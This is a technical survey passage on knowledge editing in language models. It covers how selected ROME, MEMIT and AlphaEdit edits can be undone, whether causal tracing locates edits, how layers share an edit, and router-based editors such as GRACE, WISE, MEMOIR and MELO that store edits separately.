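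### Undoing 50 edits out of 1,000

Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 edits and undid 50 of them. They left out ROME because it performs poorly with so many edits. The table shows the CounterFact results, with the same pairs of numbers as before.

| 50 of 1,000 CounterFact edits undone | Gates | Re-editing |
|---|---|---|
| SimIE, GPT-2 XL | 36% / 92% | 75% / 78% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 61% / 79% | 74% / 73% |
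| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 76% / 80% | 89% / 79% |
| SimIE, Llama 3 8B | 63% / 81% | 81% / 80% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 28% / 30% | 100% / 0% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 44% / 55% | 56% / 62% |

On GPT-2 XL, the gates still undid most of the listed edits but damaged more of the others. As the number of edits rose from 100 to 1,000, agreement on the facts to keep fell from 73% to 36% with SimIE, but only from 84% to 76% with AlphaEdit. How separable the edits are therefore depends on more than their number.

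On zsRE, the gates again preserved more edits in GPT-2 XL than re-editing did. They kept 72% to 81% of the other answers, depending on the editor, while re-editing kept 41% to 58%. Both methods undid nearly all the listed facts.

Llama 3 with 1,000 MEMIT edits scored 100% and 0% because re-editing changed nothing. Jiang and colleagues attribute this failure partly to strong entanglement between the edits, but the edited model may have broken down. Its answers to the listed CounterFact prompts never matched the original model's, and the KL divergence between the two models was about 17, compared with 3.8 after 100 edits. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether a working model's edits can be separated.

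### Testing with the editor's own prompts

In the experiments so far, Jiang and colleagues measured success on the same reworded prompts they had used to train the gates, so the 96% for GPT-2 XL could partly reflect a fit to those prompts. To check whether the method removes edits, they also tested it on the prompts the editor had used, which were not in the training data. The table shows the results for 50 of 100 ROME edits.

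| | Facts to undo: training prompts | Facts to undo: editor's prompts | Facts to keep: editor's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 96% | 59% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B, CounterFact | 84% | 49% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | 76% | 46% | 100% |
| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | 97% | 71% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B, zsRE | 95% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B, zsRE | 73% | 56% | 93% |

Before gating, answers to the editor's prompts matched the original model's at most 5% of the time on CounterFact and 20% on zsRE. After gating, the first answer on CounterFact still differed from the original model's for about half of the supposedly undone facts. This only partly supports Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the reversal generalises to the original prompts. The figures don't show how many of the differing answers were the edited object.

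The edits meant to be kept were preserved better on the editor's prompts than on reworded ones, with 100% agreement compared with 84% on Llama 3 with CounterFact. So an edit seems harder to remove at its original wording, whether or not it was chosen for removal. Training with noise helped reverse the chosen edits. On Llama 3's zsRE facts, the KL divergence from the original model was 1.1 with noise and 3.2 without it.

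The reference model is not the main cause of the shortfall. With 1,000 SimIE edits to GPT-2 XL, it agreed with the original model on 92% of the facts to undo when tested with the editor's prompts, compared with 62% for the gated model and 37% for the re-edited model. Deleting the top parts removes the edits however the prompt is worded, while the selective methods partly learn to correct particular prompts.

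Getting the original answer back does not prove that an edit has been removed. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes models that appear to have accepted an edit but revert to the original fact when given carefully crafted prompts. It attributes this to later attention modules, which bring information about the original fact to the last position in the prompt. The weights are the same for both prompts, so the old answer can appear while the whole edit is still there. A stronger test of removal would therefore use many unrelated wordings or examine the weights directly.

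### Does each edit have its own place in the weights?

Jiang and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that edits are sparse and separable within the largest singular parts when the number of edits is moderate. By sparse, they mean that each edit depends on relatively few entries of the singular vectors. Their main argument is that many unlisted edits survive even though the loss does not explicitly protect them.

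The idea comes from Li and Chu's *AdaEdit* (2025). Their 2024 paper, *Can We Continually Edit Language Models?*, partly attributed the loss of earlier edits to interference between redundant parameters. For *AdaEdit*, they computed MEMIT updates for 500 facts on Llama 2 7B and GPT-J and set 80% of the entries to zero. The edits still worked, so they concluded that at least 80% of the entries are redundant. They then built an editor that applies an SVD to each update, keeps only the largest entries of the top singular vectors, and rescales the vectors before adding the update to the model. After 3,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama 3, it succeeded on 97.3% of the editing prompts, compared with 97.2% for AlphaEdit.

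These experiments support a weaker claim than the claim about separate edits. Li and Chu studied the update matrix, whereas the gates act on the edited matrix, where the edits are mixed with everything the model learned in training. They also found that keeping a random fifth of the entries worked, and so did keeping the largest fifth. If a random fifth is enough, the information is probably spread redundantly over many entries, which is nearly the opposite of each edit having a few entries of its own.

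Even sparse edits may not be separate, because they may all use the same few entries. Holmov and colleagues' mask provides some evidence of this, since switching off one fixed set of entries undid most of a batch of new edits.

The unlisted edits may have survived for another reason. Their survival depended heavily on the second loss term, which penalises changes at every token except the last token of a listed subject. This term makes training favour changes that affect the listed subjects' keys and little else. Most other subjects have very different keys, so their edits would tend to survive even if every edit used the same entries of the singular vectors.

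A comparison of the two sides of the SVD fits this explanation. On the training prompts, the full method undid 76% of the CounterFact facts in Llama 3, compared with 74% with gates only on the input directions and 53% with gates only on the output directions. On the editor's prompts, these figures fell to 46%, 12% and 1%, so both sides seem to matter for a reversal that carries over to other wordings.

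GPT-2 XL has 256 × (1,600 + 6,400) gates, about two million, and training adjusts them to fit the answers to at most 50 prompts. Many different settings could probably give the same answers, so finding one that works doesn't show where the edit was. Re-editing also changes chosen answers and keeps many others, but it doesn't try to find the first edit in the weights.

A more direct test of the hypothesis would be to train gates for each fact separately, then check whether gates for different facts shrink different entries and whether repeated runs for the same fact shrink the same ones. Another would be to train gates to change facts that nobody had edited. If that worked equally well, the gates would be acting as another editor rather than locating edits.

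A researcher who still had the original weights could also check how much of an edit's own contribution the gates remove. For single-layer edits, they would compare the repaired matrix with the one the editor would have written without the listed facts. The two matrices could differ greatly even if the models gave the same answers. In GPT-2 XL, gating changes the directions of all 256 top parts, so the repair itself can have a rank of up to 512. If the repair was meant to leave only 50 of 100 edits in the model, the difference from the original weights could still have a rank of up to 612.

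## Finding which layers carry an edit

MEMIT spreads each fact over several layers, which made it harder to undo selected edits on Llama 3. A repair might do less damage if it changed only the layers the fact depends on most. The usual way to find them is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues developed to locate where a model recalls facts it learned in training. They used it to choose which layers ROME and MEMIT edit, but later work found that causal tracing barely predicts which layers can be edited successfully.

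### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing damages a model's view of the subject and then checks which internal states can repair the answer:

1. Run the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" normally. Save the hidden state of every token after every layer, and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" should fall.
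3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with the state saved in step 1. Let the later layers continue from there. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" is that state's indirect effect.
4. Do this for every token and layer, and average over several noise samples and many facts.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example prompt for GPT-J for which noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.

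Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the noisy run. Restoring the state after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. The effect at the subject's last token was new, and Meng and colleagues took it as evidence that middle layers recall facts while processing the subject.

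To find out which modules were responsible, they restored the outputs of MLPs or attention modules instead of whole hidden states. Restoring a single module's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in all four models it covers, and also restores several layers at once. Restoring layers together limits how precisely tracing can locate anything. For example, the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL was at layer 17, but it was measured by restoring layers 13 to 22 together.

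Meng and colleagues also restored hidden states while freezing the MLP outputs for the subject's last token at their noisy values. If a state's effect disappears, that effect must have depended on the MLPs above it. They used this test to choose a single layer for ROME and a range of layers for MEMIT. In GPT-J, using 501 facts, freezing the MLPs made the most difference at layers 3 to 8, so they edited those. Freezing attention in the same way made little difference. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses the same test to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, and also compares eight possible ranges by writing the same 1,000 CounterFact records into each.

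These choices are based on averages, and individual facts can differ. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL recalls the maker of Windows Media Player mainly at the word "Windows", although their editing methods would write a new maker at the last token of the name.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Hase and colleagues tested whether the trace of an individual fact predicts how well editing that fact works at a given layer. They traced 652 CounterFact facts in GPT-J, restoring five MLP layers at a time, and used ROME to edit the facts at nine layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new object's probability that it achieved.

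At ROME's default layer (layer 6 counting from one, or layer 5 in Meng and colleagues' numbering), the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained variance by only 0.1 percentage points.

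The 94.7% figure is less impressive than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably came from that one layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. Other experiments by Hase and colleagues partly answer this objection. They used ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning to try erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject. Across all the combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, yet it added at most 3.2 points.

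Tracing helped most when the model was fine-tuned to answer correctly despite the noise, the task most like tracing itself. Using MEMIT to spread the edit over five layers did not help, even though those layers could then exactly match the five restored in tracing. The tests covered short English prompts and two models of at most six billion parameters.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a representation carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can alter the model's answer. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered at other layers, so that an editor can write a fact into many layers even if training stored it in only a few.

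Later work has questioned both halves of the original argument. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many facts do not show the division between an early and a late site. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe a case where the best edits at random locations worked as well as aligning the full model. They edited internal representations rather than weights, so their example does not directly test ROME. But it weakens the argument that ROME's success in the middle layers confirms that facts are stored there.

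Shi and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because tracing follows the old object, while an editor has to promote the new one. They converted LLaMA-7B's hidden states at every layer into next-word predictions for 10,000 prompts and compared how the old and new objects ranked. In the low layers, at the subject's last token, the old object rose in rank while the new one barely moved. In the high layers, at the end of the prompt, the old object became more probable and the new one less probable. Their editor therefore changes both regions. But their comparison is also an average, so it does not identify the best layer for a particular fact.

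Choosing a separate layer for each fact may be unnecessary. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) examines whether one fixed layer can do nearly as well as the best layer for each edit, and proposes using gradients to find that layer. The results of Hase and colleagues make this plausible, since the choice of layer predicted edit success far better than the trace of the individual fact did. Their results also mean that a trace of the original fact is a poor guide to where an editor wrote the new one.

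### Why the layers' contributions do not add up

Suppose we have both the original and the edited weights and want to know how much layer 6 contributes to the Space Needle edit. Let k be the subject's key at that layer in the original model and k′ its key in the edited one. The edit changes the MLP's output by

(W + ΔW)k′ − Wk = ΔW k′ + W(k′ − k)

The first term comes from the layer's own update. The second comes from its old weights, which now receive a different key because of the edits to lower layers. It is unclear whether to credit the second term to layer 6 or to those lower layers. Layer 3 is the lowest edited layer in GPT-J, so its keys are unchanged and the second term is zero. Edits to lower layers can also change the output of attention, which adds further terms.

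The updates also depend on one another. MEMIT edits the layers from lowest to highest and computes each update to close a share of the remaining gap, so layer 6's update depends on how far the updates at layers 3 to 5 fell short. Removing the update at layer 3 therefore leaves the higher updates in a model that differs from the one MEMIT computed them for.

A simple example shows how uneven the shares can become. Set the requested change to 1 and suppose that every layer achieves half of what MEMIT asks of it. Ignore propagation, meaning any response of the old weights and attention to the changes below. Layer 3 is asked for a sixth and supplies a twelfth, or 0.08. That leaves a gap of 0.92. Layer 4 is asked for a fifth of it and supplies half of that, and so on:

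| Layer | Gap before the update | Share requested | Share supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

Together, the six layers supply 0.77 of the change, and layer 8 supplies nearly three times as much as layer 3. This imbalance arises entirely because layers fall short of their shares. If each layer achieved nine tenths of its share, the contributions would range only from 0.15 to 0.19.

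For a single fact, a layer achieves half its share when kᵀC⁻¹k is 1 and nine tenths when it is 9. kᵀC⁻¹k differs between facts and between layers, and in a batch, crosstalk from other edits also changes how much of its share a layer achieves. Each of a thousand facts written together could therefore be distributed differently over the same six layers.

### Three tests that can disagree

There are at least three ways to test which layers an edit depends on:

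- Trace the edited model. Add noise to the subject, restore one state from the edited model's clean run, and measure the probability of "Paris". This shows which states carry enough information for the model to produce the new object, and it requires only the edited weights.
- Restore one layer's original weights and leave the other edits in place. The drop in the probability of "Paris" shows how much the edited model needs that layer's update.
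- Keep one layer's edit and restore the original weights everywhere else. The probability of "Paris" then shows what that update can do alone.

In the six-layer example, the second and third tests agree if we measure the change in the hidden state after layer 8. Restoring a layer removes exactly what it would supply alone:

| | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
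| Only this layer edited | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Only this layer restored | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

They can disagree when we measure the model's answer instead. Suppose the model answers "Paris" only when the change reaches 0.7. Restoring any one layer then removes that answer, so every layer seems essential, yet no layer can produce the answer alone. If 0.6 is enough, only layer 8 seems essential. If 0.5 is enough, restoring any single layer leaves the answer unchanged, and someone might conclude that none of the six carries the edit.

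The single-edit and restoration tests can also disagree because edits in lower layers change the keys that higher layers receive. When only layer 3 keeps its edit, it receives the correct key, but when only layer 8 keeps its edit, it receives the original key instead of the k′ for which MEMIT computed its update. Restoring weights has the opposite bias. Restoring layer 8 removes only that layer's own term, ΔW k′, from the hidden state, while restoring layer 3 also shifts the keys of all the edited layers above it. Propagation therefore distorts the single-edit test least at the lowest edited layer and the restoration test least at the highest.

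Tracing can even show a large effect at an unedited layer. The hidden state after layer 2 contains much of the subject's identity, though nothing from the edit. Restoring it gives layers 3 to 8 nearly the right keys, and their edits then supply "Paris". Freezing the later MLP outputs, as Meng and colleagues did, would reduce this effect. In the example, the restored states would then carry 0.08 of the change after layer 3, 0.18 after layer 4, and rising amounts up to 0.77 after layer 8. But a restored state also carries information the model had before the edit, so one would have to compare the trace with the same trace on the original model.

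### What studies of MEMIT edits have measured

*Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) describes the closest match to the single-edit test. Its "simulated editing" adds a layer's share of the residual to that layer's MLP output and measures how much more likely this makes the new object. Because the weights do not change, the test measures the effect of the output change MEMIT aims for at that layer, rather than the change its weight update produces.

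Simulated editing may also be biased towards the higher layers. If it measures the gap on the unedited model every time, it assigns the whole gap to layer 8 and a sixth of it to layer 3. In a real edit, the lower layers would already have closed part of the gap before MEMIT reached layer 8. In the six-layer example, the change requested at layer 8 would then be only about 2.7 times the change requested at layer 3, instead of six times.

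Holmov and colleagues measured how much each module adds to the score of an answer. After MEMIT edited layers 13 to 17 of one model, the MLPs in those layers contributed only slightly more than before. Most of the increase came from attention in later layers. In another model, edited at layers 4 to 8, the contribution of the MLPs in those layers barely changed, while attention's contribution rose sharply at layers 17 to 22.

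The layers that add most to the new answer may not be the ones the editor changed. The edited layers still matter, because the later attention modules have the same weights as before and can only be responding to changes in the edited layers' output. Someone looking for the edit by measuring direct contributions to the answer would probably search the wrong layers.

No published study appears to have traced individual facts through the layers after a mass edit. *Circuit-Diff* is close, but it edits only one fact per model. It represents the model's computation with a transcoder, which replaces the MLPs and breaks their computation into more interpretable features. The transcoder stays fixed while the model changes, and its accuracy falls sharply as the number of edits grows. Youssef and colleagues include a thousand MEMIT edits in their reversal experiments, but they truncate all the edited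 matrices together. Jiang and colleagues gate one layer at a time from the top down, but they don't measure how much of each fact a layer holds.

The missing experiment would not need much computing. Six edited layers allow 64 combinations of original and edited weights, and one can test all thousand facts on each combination. For each fact, one could then average each layer's effect over every possible order of adding the six updates. This average is called the Shapley value in game theory. The six values for a fact always add up to the total effect, which neither weight test guarantees. The values would still depend on how one scores the answer. For example, if the score only records whether the answer reaches a threshold, and a fact needs all six updates to reach it, each layer gets exactly a sixth of the effect, however much it added to the hidden state.

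The weights provide a more direct measure. Running a prompt about a subject through the edited model gives the key k′ at every layer, and ΔW k′ is what that layer's update adds for the subject, including crosstalk from the rest of the batch. Someone who knew all the edited subjects and had C for each layer could remove the crosstalk by applying the recovery formula R = ΔW K (I + G⁻¹) one layer at a time. The edited model gives suitable keys even for the higher layers, because MEMIT collected each layer's keys after it had finished changing the layers below.

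### Identifying the edited layers without the original weights

With both sets of weights, it is easy to see which layers an editor changed: ΔW is zero everywhere else. Youssef and colleagues looked for a way to do this from the edited weights alone. Their test relies on the form of a ROME update. Every column of ΔW is a multiple of the residual r, so each column points either along r or directly against it. (They write the matrix the other way round and call these rows.)

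In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the columns of ΔW pointed the same way. Adding ΔW to W therefore pulls most of W's columns towards a common direction and makes them more similar. Youssef and colleagues measured this similarity as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of columns. Editing increased the average more than 175-fold for one relation in GPT-2 XL and more than 25-fold for another in GPT-J. When they plotted the average for every layer, the edited matrix stood out clearly.

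The test failed on Llama 3, where about half the columns pointed in each direction and the similarity did not rise significantly. The difference may come from how the models compute their keys. The nonlinear function in the GPT models turns most of its inputs into small negative numbers, so many entries of a key have the same sign. Llama 3 multiplies two signals, so the entries of its keys can easily be positive or negative.

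Youssef and colleagues tested this only on single ROME edits, but the test might also pick out the edited layers of a GPT-J model after a large MEMIT batch. If most entries of each edit's input direction share a sign, each edit adds some of its own residual to nearly every column. The columns then share the sum of these additions, and the relative size of this common part need not shrink even after a thousand edits whose residuals point in many directions. The test would not show which facts those layers contain, because the common direction is a blend of all the residuals.

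## Editors that keep each edit apart by design

Most of the difficulties so far come from adding every edit to the same few matrices. An editor can avoid this by leaving the original weights alone and storing each edit elsewhere. The model then needs a router to determine whether a stored edit applies to a given prompt and, if so, which one. Most designs store several edits together, either to save memory or to help the edits generalise, so separating them is not as easy as reading a list.

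### A codebook of corrections

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attach a codebook to one layer of a model. Each entry contains an address, a replacement vector and a radius. The address is the vector that enters the layer when the model reads the prompt. In models that generate text, it comes from the prompt's last token, whereas ROME and MEMIT take their keys from the last token of the subject. GRACE writes an edit as follows:

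1. Run the prompt, record its address, and find the nearest address already in the codebook.
2. If the two are far apart, create a new entry. Gradient descent adjusts the replacement vector for 100 steps so that the model gives the new answer.
3. If they are close and have the same answer, create no entry. Widen the old entry's radius to cover the new prompt.
4. If they are close but have different answers, shrink the old radius to half the distance between the addresses, and create a new entry with the same radius.

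When a later prompt falls within the radius of the nearest address, the stored vector replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the original weights compute the output. The address reflects the whole prompt, so two facts about the Space Needle can have different addresses and avoid the key overlap that makes them inseparable in MEMIT.

Because of step 3, the codebook can have fewer entries than edits. After 1,000 zsRE edits to T5, a question-answering model with 60 million parameters, it had 137 entries. After 1,392 sentence corrections to GPT-2 XL, it had 1,341, because nearly every corrected sentence was unique. If the Space Needle and another tower share an entry for "Paris", deleting the entry undoes both edits. The codebook does not record the other tower's address, so it does not show how far to shrink the radius to remove only that tower's edit.

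Collisions under step 4 also have lasting effects. Shrinking an entry's radius can exclude prompts that the entry had absorbed earlier, and those edits are lost without a record. Deleting the newer entry does not restore the old radius. Hartvigsen and colleagues say that one can easily undo edits without affecting the model, which is true of the weights because they never change. Their illustration tracks addresses and radii over 1,000 edits but does not test deletion.

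### Side memories for groups of edits

*WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) stores edits in a side memory, which starts as a copy of one output matrix W. Fine-tuning on the edited questions changes only the copy, W′. For each prompt, a router computes the length of (W′ − W)k, where k is the input to the matrix. Training pushes this length above 20 for edited prompts and below 5 for unrelated ones. The model uses W′ when the length exceeds the smallest value recorded for any edit.

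W′ − W is a weight difference like the ones in earlier sections, so anyone with both matrices can run the router's test on a pool of candidate questions. After 1,000 zsRE edits, nearly all unrelated questions had values below 10, so the test should pick out most of the edited questions.

WISE separates edits in the side memory only by group. With the default settings, 1,000 edits form two groups of 500. A random mask for each group selects 20% of the matrix's entries, and training on that group can change only those entries. The two masks share 4% of the matrix's entries, a fifth of each mask's selection. Edits within a group can overwrite one another, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

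WISE then merges the groups into one matrix. It drops the smallest changes, chooses a sign for each entry, and averages the changes with that sign. Someone who kept the masks could still attribute many entries to one group, but not those in the overlap. Removing the overlap would make the groups easier to separate, but the edits would work less well. With five groups and 1,000 zsRE edits on LLaMA-2-7B, the model answered 73% of the edited questions correctly with overlapping masks and 64% without overlap. Wang and colleagues think the shared entries act as anchors that help the groups fit together.

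A variant keeps several side memories, and a router picks the one that responds most strongly to a prompt. Deleting one memory would remove all the edits in it, often hundreds, without changing the other memories. But after 3,000 edits, the router chose the right memory only about 60% of the time. The model would have correctly answered 75% of the edited questions and 70% of the rephrased ones with perfect routing, but the average of the two was about 60% with the real router. Training each memory not to respond to edits from earlier groups raised the router's accuracy to 88%.

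### Weights selected by the prompt

*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt to choose which weights an edit can change. It adds a second matrix, initially all zeros, beside W. For each edit, it averages the layer's input over the prompt's tokens, subtracts the average for 100 unrelated prompts, and marks the largest entries of the result (4,096 of 14,336 for LLaMA-3-8B). A fixed shuffle then moves the marks to other positions, so that edits don't all use the entries that matter most to the model. Training can change only the second matrix's 4,096 columns at the new positions.

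A database stores this set of positions, called the edit's mask. For a new prompt, the router computes a mask and finds the saved mask that shares the most positions with it. If the overlap passes a threshold, the second matrix acts on the prompt through the saved mask; otherwise, the second matrix stays off.

The layers below the edit never change, so an edited prompt always produces exactly the mask that MEMOIR saved for it. Someone with the database could count the edits and check candidate prompts for exact matches. To find a match, they would need the editor's wording, whereas with KSTER they would need only the subject's name.

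The edits are much less separate in the weights. Only three sets of 4,096 columns fit into 14,336 without overlapping. Two random sets would share about 1,170 columns, and 1,000 edits would use each column an average of 286 times. Masks for similar prompts overlap even more, because the router uses that overlap to recognise rephrasings.

Deleting a saved mask would stop the model from looking up that edit, but the edit's changes would remain in columns that other edits use. The edit's prompt might also match another saved mask closely enough to activate that mask's edit instead. Clearing all of the edit's 4,096 columns would erase it, but would also clear more than a quarter of the columns that a typical other edit uses.

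### Adapters selected by a router

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter adds a product BA to a weight matrix, where B has only a few columns and A only a few rows. *MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives each batch of edits its own columns of B and rows of A, which together form a block. A database stores an address and block number for each edit, and groups nearby addresses that have the same answer into clusters. When a prompt falls inside a cluster's radius, the model activates only the block of the closest address.

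This database has an address for every edit it still holds, so it is closer to a list of edits than GRACE's codebook is. But many edits can share one block of weights. In one example, 100 edits share a block of rank two, which has far too few directions to give each edit its own. Removing an address could disable a single edit, but deleting a block's weights would remove every edit in it.

If a new edit lands near a cluster with a different answer, MELO shrinks the cluster and deletes from its database any earlier edits that are now outside it. The model can no longer use those edits, although their effects on the block's weights remain. Yu and colleagues found that a larger initial radius reduced the number of clusters but caused more conflicts and forgotten edits.

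*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) presents a successor called SoLA, which gives each edit its own key in a routing table. Deleting the key undoes the edit.

### Tests that delete edits

SoLA's rollback test compares the model's answers before an edit, after the edit, and after the edit's key is deleted. In the zsRE examples, deleting a key restored the model's original answer, while edits whose keys remained kept their new answers. These examples show that the mechanism works, but they do not show how often it would fail across thousands of similar edits.

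*Engram Injection* (2026) reports a deletion test on facts from TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors. Its method stores the facts in a separate bank of removable memories. Recall of the facts to be forgotten was 1% before they entered the bank, 98% afterwards, and 1% again after their removal. Recall of the other facts stayed at 97%. Jiang and colleagues' gates, which work on shared matrices, changed many more of the answers that should have stayed the same. The models and facts differ between the two studies, but separate storage clearly avoids most of the unintended changes to other facts.

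Disabling an edit may not erase it. If a developer deletes an edit's key but leaves its adapter on disk, someone could still load the adapter and recover the fact. This matters much more for private data than for a wrong answer about the Space Needle.

*Engram Injection* also attaches a date to each update so that the old and new versions of a fact don't collide. On CounterFact, the new answer succeeded in at least 96% of cases for dates when the update applied. For earlier dates, the model still preferred the old answer 99% of the time.

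### How well separate edits work

The MEMOIR paper compares several editors by making up to 15,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B, one at a time. Each table cell gives accuracy on edited questions, accuracy on rephrased questions, and the share of unrelated questions whose answers did not change.

| zsRE, LLaMA-3-8B | 1,000 edits | 15,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100% / 37% / 100% | 99% / 28% / 100% |
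| WISE | 66% / 64% / 100% | 43% / 41% / 100% |
| MEMOIR | 94% / 85% / 100% | 87% / 78% / 98% |
| AlphaEdit | 84% / 77% / 56% | 2% / 2% / 0% |

The three editors with routers left unrelated answers almost unchanged, even after 15,000 edits. They depend on their routers for this. When Wang and colleagues removed MEMOIR's matching step after 1,000 edits, the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same fell from 100% to 68%, and accuracy on rephrased questions fell from 85% to 77%.

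GRACE keeps edits furthest apart but handles rephrasing worst. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B in the WISE experiments, it answered 93% of edited questions correctly but only 8% of rephrased ones. The WISE paper attributes this to repeated splits, which shrink the radii until rephrased questions fall outside them. Starting radii from 1 to 500 all gave poor results. The paper also suggests that the last token's vector is a poor measure of meaning in models that process text only from left to right. GRACE did much better on T5, which has a separate encoder for the question. Yu and colleagues measured its F1 on rephrased zsRE questions at 0.94, compared with 0.97 for MELO.

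But shrinking radii cannot be the whole explanation. A question outside every radius gets the unedited model's answer, and the unedited LLaMA-2-7B scored 36% on this dataset. If the rephrased questions are about as hard, the 8% score suggests that many of them matched the wrong entry.

*EngramEdit* (2026) handles rephrased prompts by updating the memory for several wordings of a fact together. It reports a clear lead on these prompts through 5,000 CounterFact and zsRE edits. But a fact stored under several wordings is presumably harder to delete, because one has to find every place it is stored.

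### Perpendicular edits in a shared matrix

Some editors keep all the edits in one matrix but try to make them perpendicular. If each edit's input direction is perpendicular to every other edit's key, then ΔW k at one subject's key contains only that subject's residual, with no crosstalk. Perpendicular output directions give weaker protection, because other edits still change the output at the Space Needle's key. Those changes are at right angles to the Space Needle's residual, so they neither strengthen nor cancel it.

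*On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes a method that restricts a new edit to output directions that earlier edits hardly use when those edits already cause too much crosstalk at the new key. It finds these directions from an SVD of the summed update, without storing the earlier vectors. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) instead reduces what the edits in a batch have in common. On facts of the form "The capital of [Country] is [City]", its edits were only a sixth as similar to their shared subspace as MEMIT's, and 92% of them succeeded. BetaEdit also steers new edits away from earlier keys.

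Less crosstalk makes it easier to compute an edit's residual from a known key, but it does not reveal the key. An SVD still cannot separate perpendicular edits of equal size, and even when it recovers the right directions, it does not identify which edit each one belongs to. *DSCA* (2026), which edits models that process both images and text, proves that edits in exactly perpendicular subspaces cannot change one another's projections. Someone who knows the subspaces can isolate the part in each one, but only because DSCA has already labeled the parts by assigning a subspace to each concept.

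A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. One GPT-J output matrix can therefore hold 16,384 perpendicular keys but only 4,096 perpendicular residuals. If each edit needed a ten-dimensional subspace, only a tenth as many edits would fit.

The available space runs out gradually. An editor cannot choose a subject's key, so it has to use the part of the key that lies outside the span of earlier keys. If keys are random and C is the identity matrix, that part holds on average a fraction 1 − N/d of the key's squared length after N edits. Producing the whole residual from that part alone requires an update about 1/√(1 − N/d) times as large as a first edit. The update is 1.4 times as large when earlier keys span half the dimensions and 10 times as large when they span 99%. The method for output directions described above blocks at most three quarters of the dimensions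 to leave some room for later edits.

Liu and colleagues note that the keys from ordinary text typically span every dimension of the same space, which leaves no direction completely free. AlphaEdit therefore needs its threshold.

A space can hold many more directions if they only have to be nearly perpendicular, but their small overlaps add up. For random keys of equal length and unrelated residuals of equal size, the total crosstalk at one key is about √(N/d) times the size of one residual, where N is the number of edits and d is the dimension of the keys. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 dimensions, so the crosstalk is about a quarter of a residual after 1,000 edits and a full residual after 16,384.

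### Memory, speed and merging

Giving each edit its own adapter separates the edits most cleanly. *LadderEdit* (2026) points out that memory use then grows in proportion to the number of edits, while a single shared adapter makes unrelated edits compete for the same capacity. It tries to reduce memory use by compressing the individual edits.

GRACE's entries are small. In the T5 experiment, each had 1,537 numbers, and all 137 entries together came to 0.35% of the model's size. Yu and colleagues say that 1,000 edits require 0.12 million trainable parameters with MELO and 0.51 million with GRACE, but their figure for GRACE assumes a separate entry for every edit. Hartvigsen and colleagues counted 70,281 trainable parameters for GRACE because the edits shared entries.

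Searching the store also takes time. GRACE made T5 32% slower, though the delay did not grow as the codebook expanded to about 4,500 entries. WISE with one merged memory increased LLaMA-2-7B's parameter count by 0.64% and made the model about 3% slower. With several memories and 3,000 edits, the model was about 7% slower.

Merging all the edits into the base weights would remove the need for a router, but it would also lose the separation between them. If MELO's blocks were all added to the original matrix, every block would act on every prompt, although each was trained to work alone. Someone with the merged weights would again have only a sum that many different sets of blocks could have produced.

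### A log beside the weights

A developer can also keep track of edits without changing how the model stores them, by using ROME or MEMIT and logging each request, its place in the sequence, the editor's settings and the matrix the edit added. *TANSAR* (2026) includes such a log for a memory that adds one rank-one term per fact to a shared matrix. To delete a fact, it subtracts the recorded term and reverses the related changes to its other records. This leaves the matrix exactly as it would be without that fact.

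The log does not have to be large. A ROME edit to one GPT-J matrix takes 16,384 numbers for the input direction and 4,096 for the output direction, so a thousand edits would take about 20 million numbers, less than a third of the matrix itself. A log of only the edit requests would fit in a short text file.

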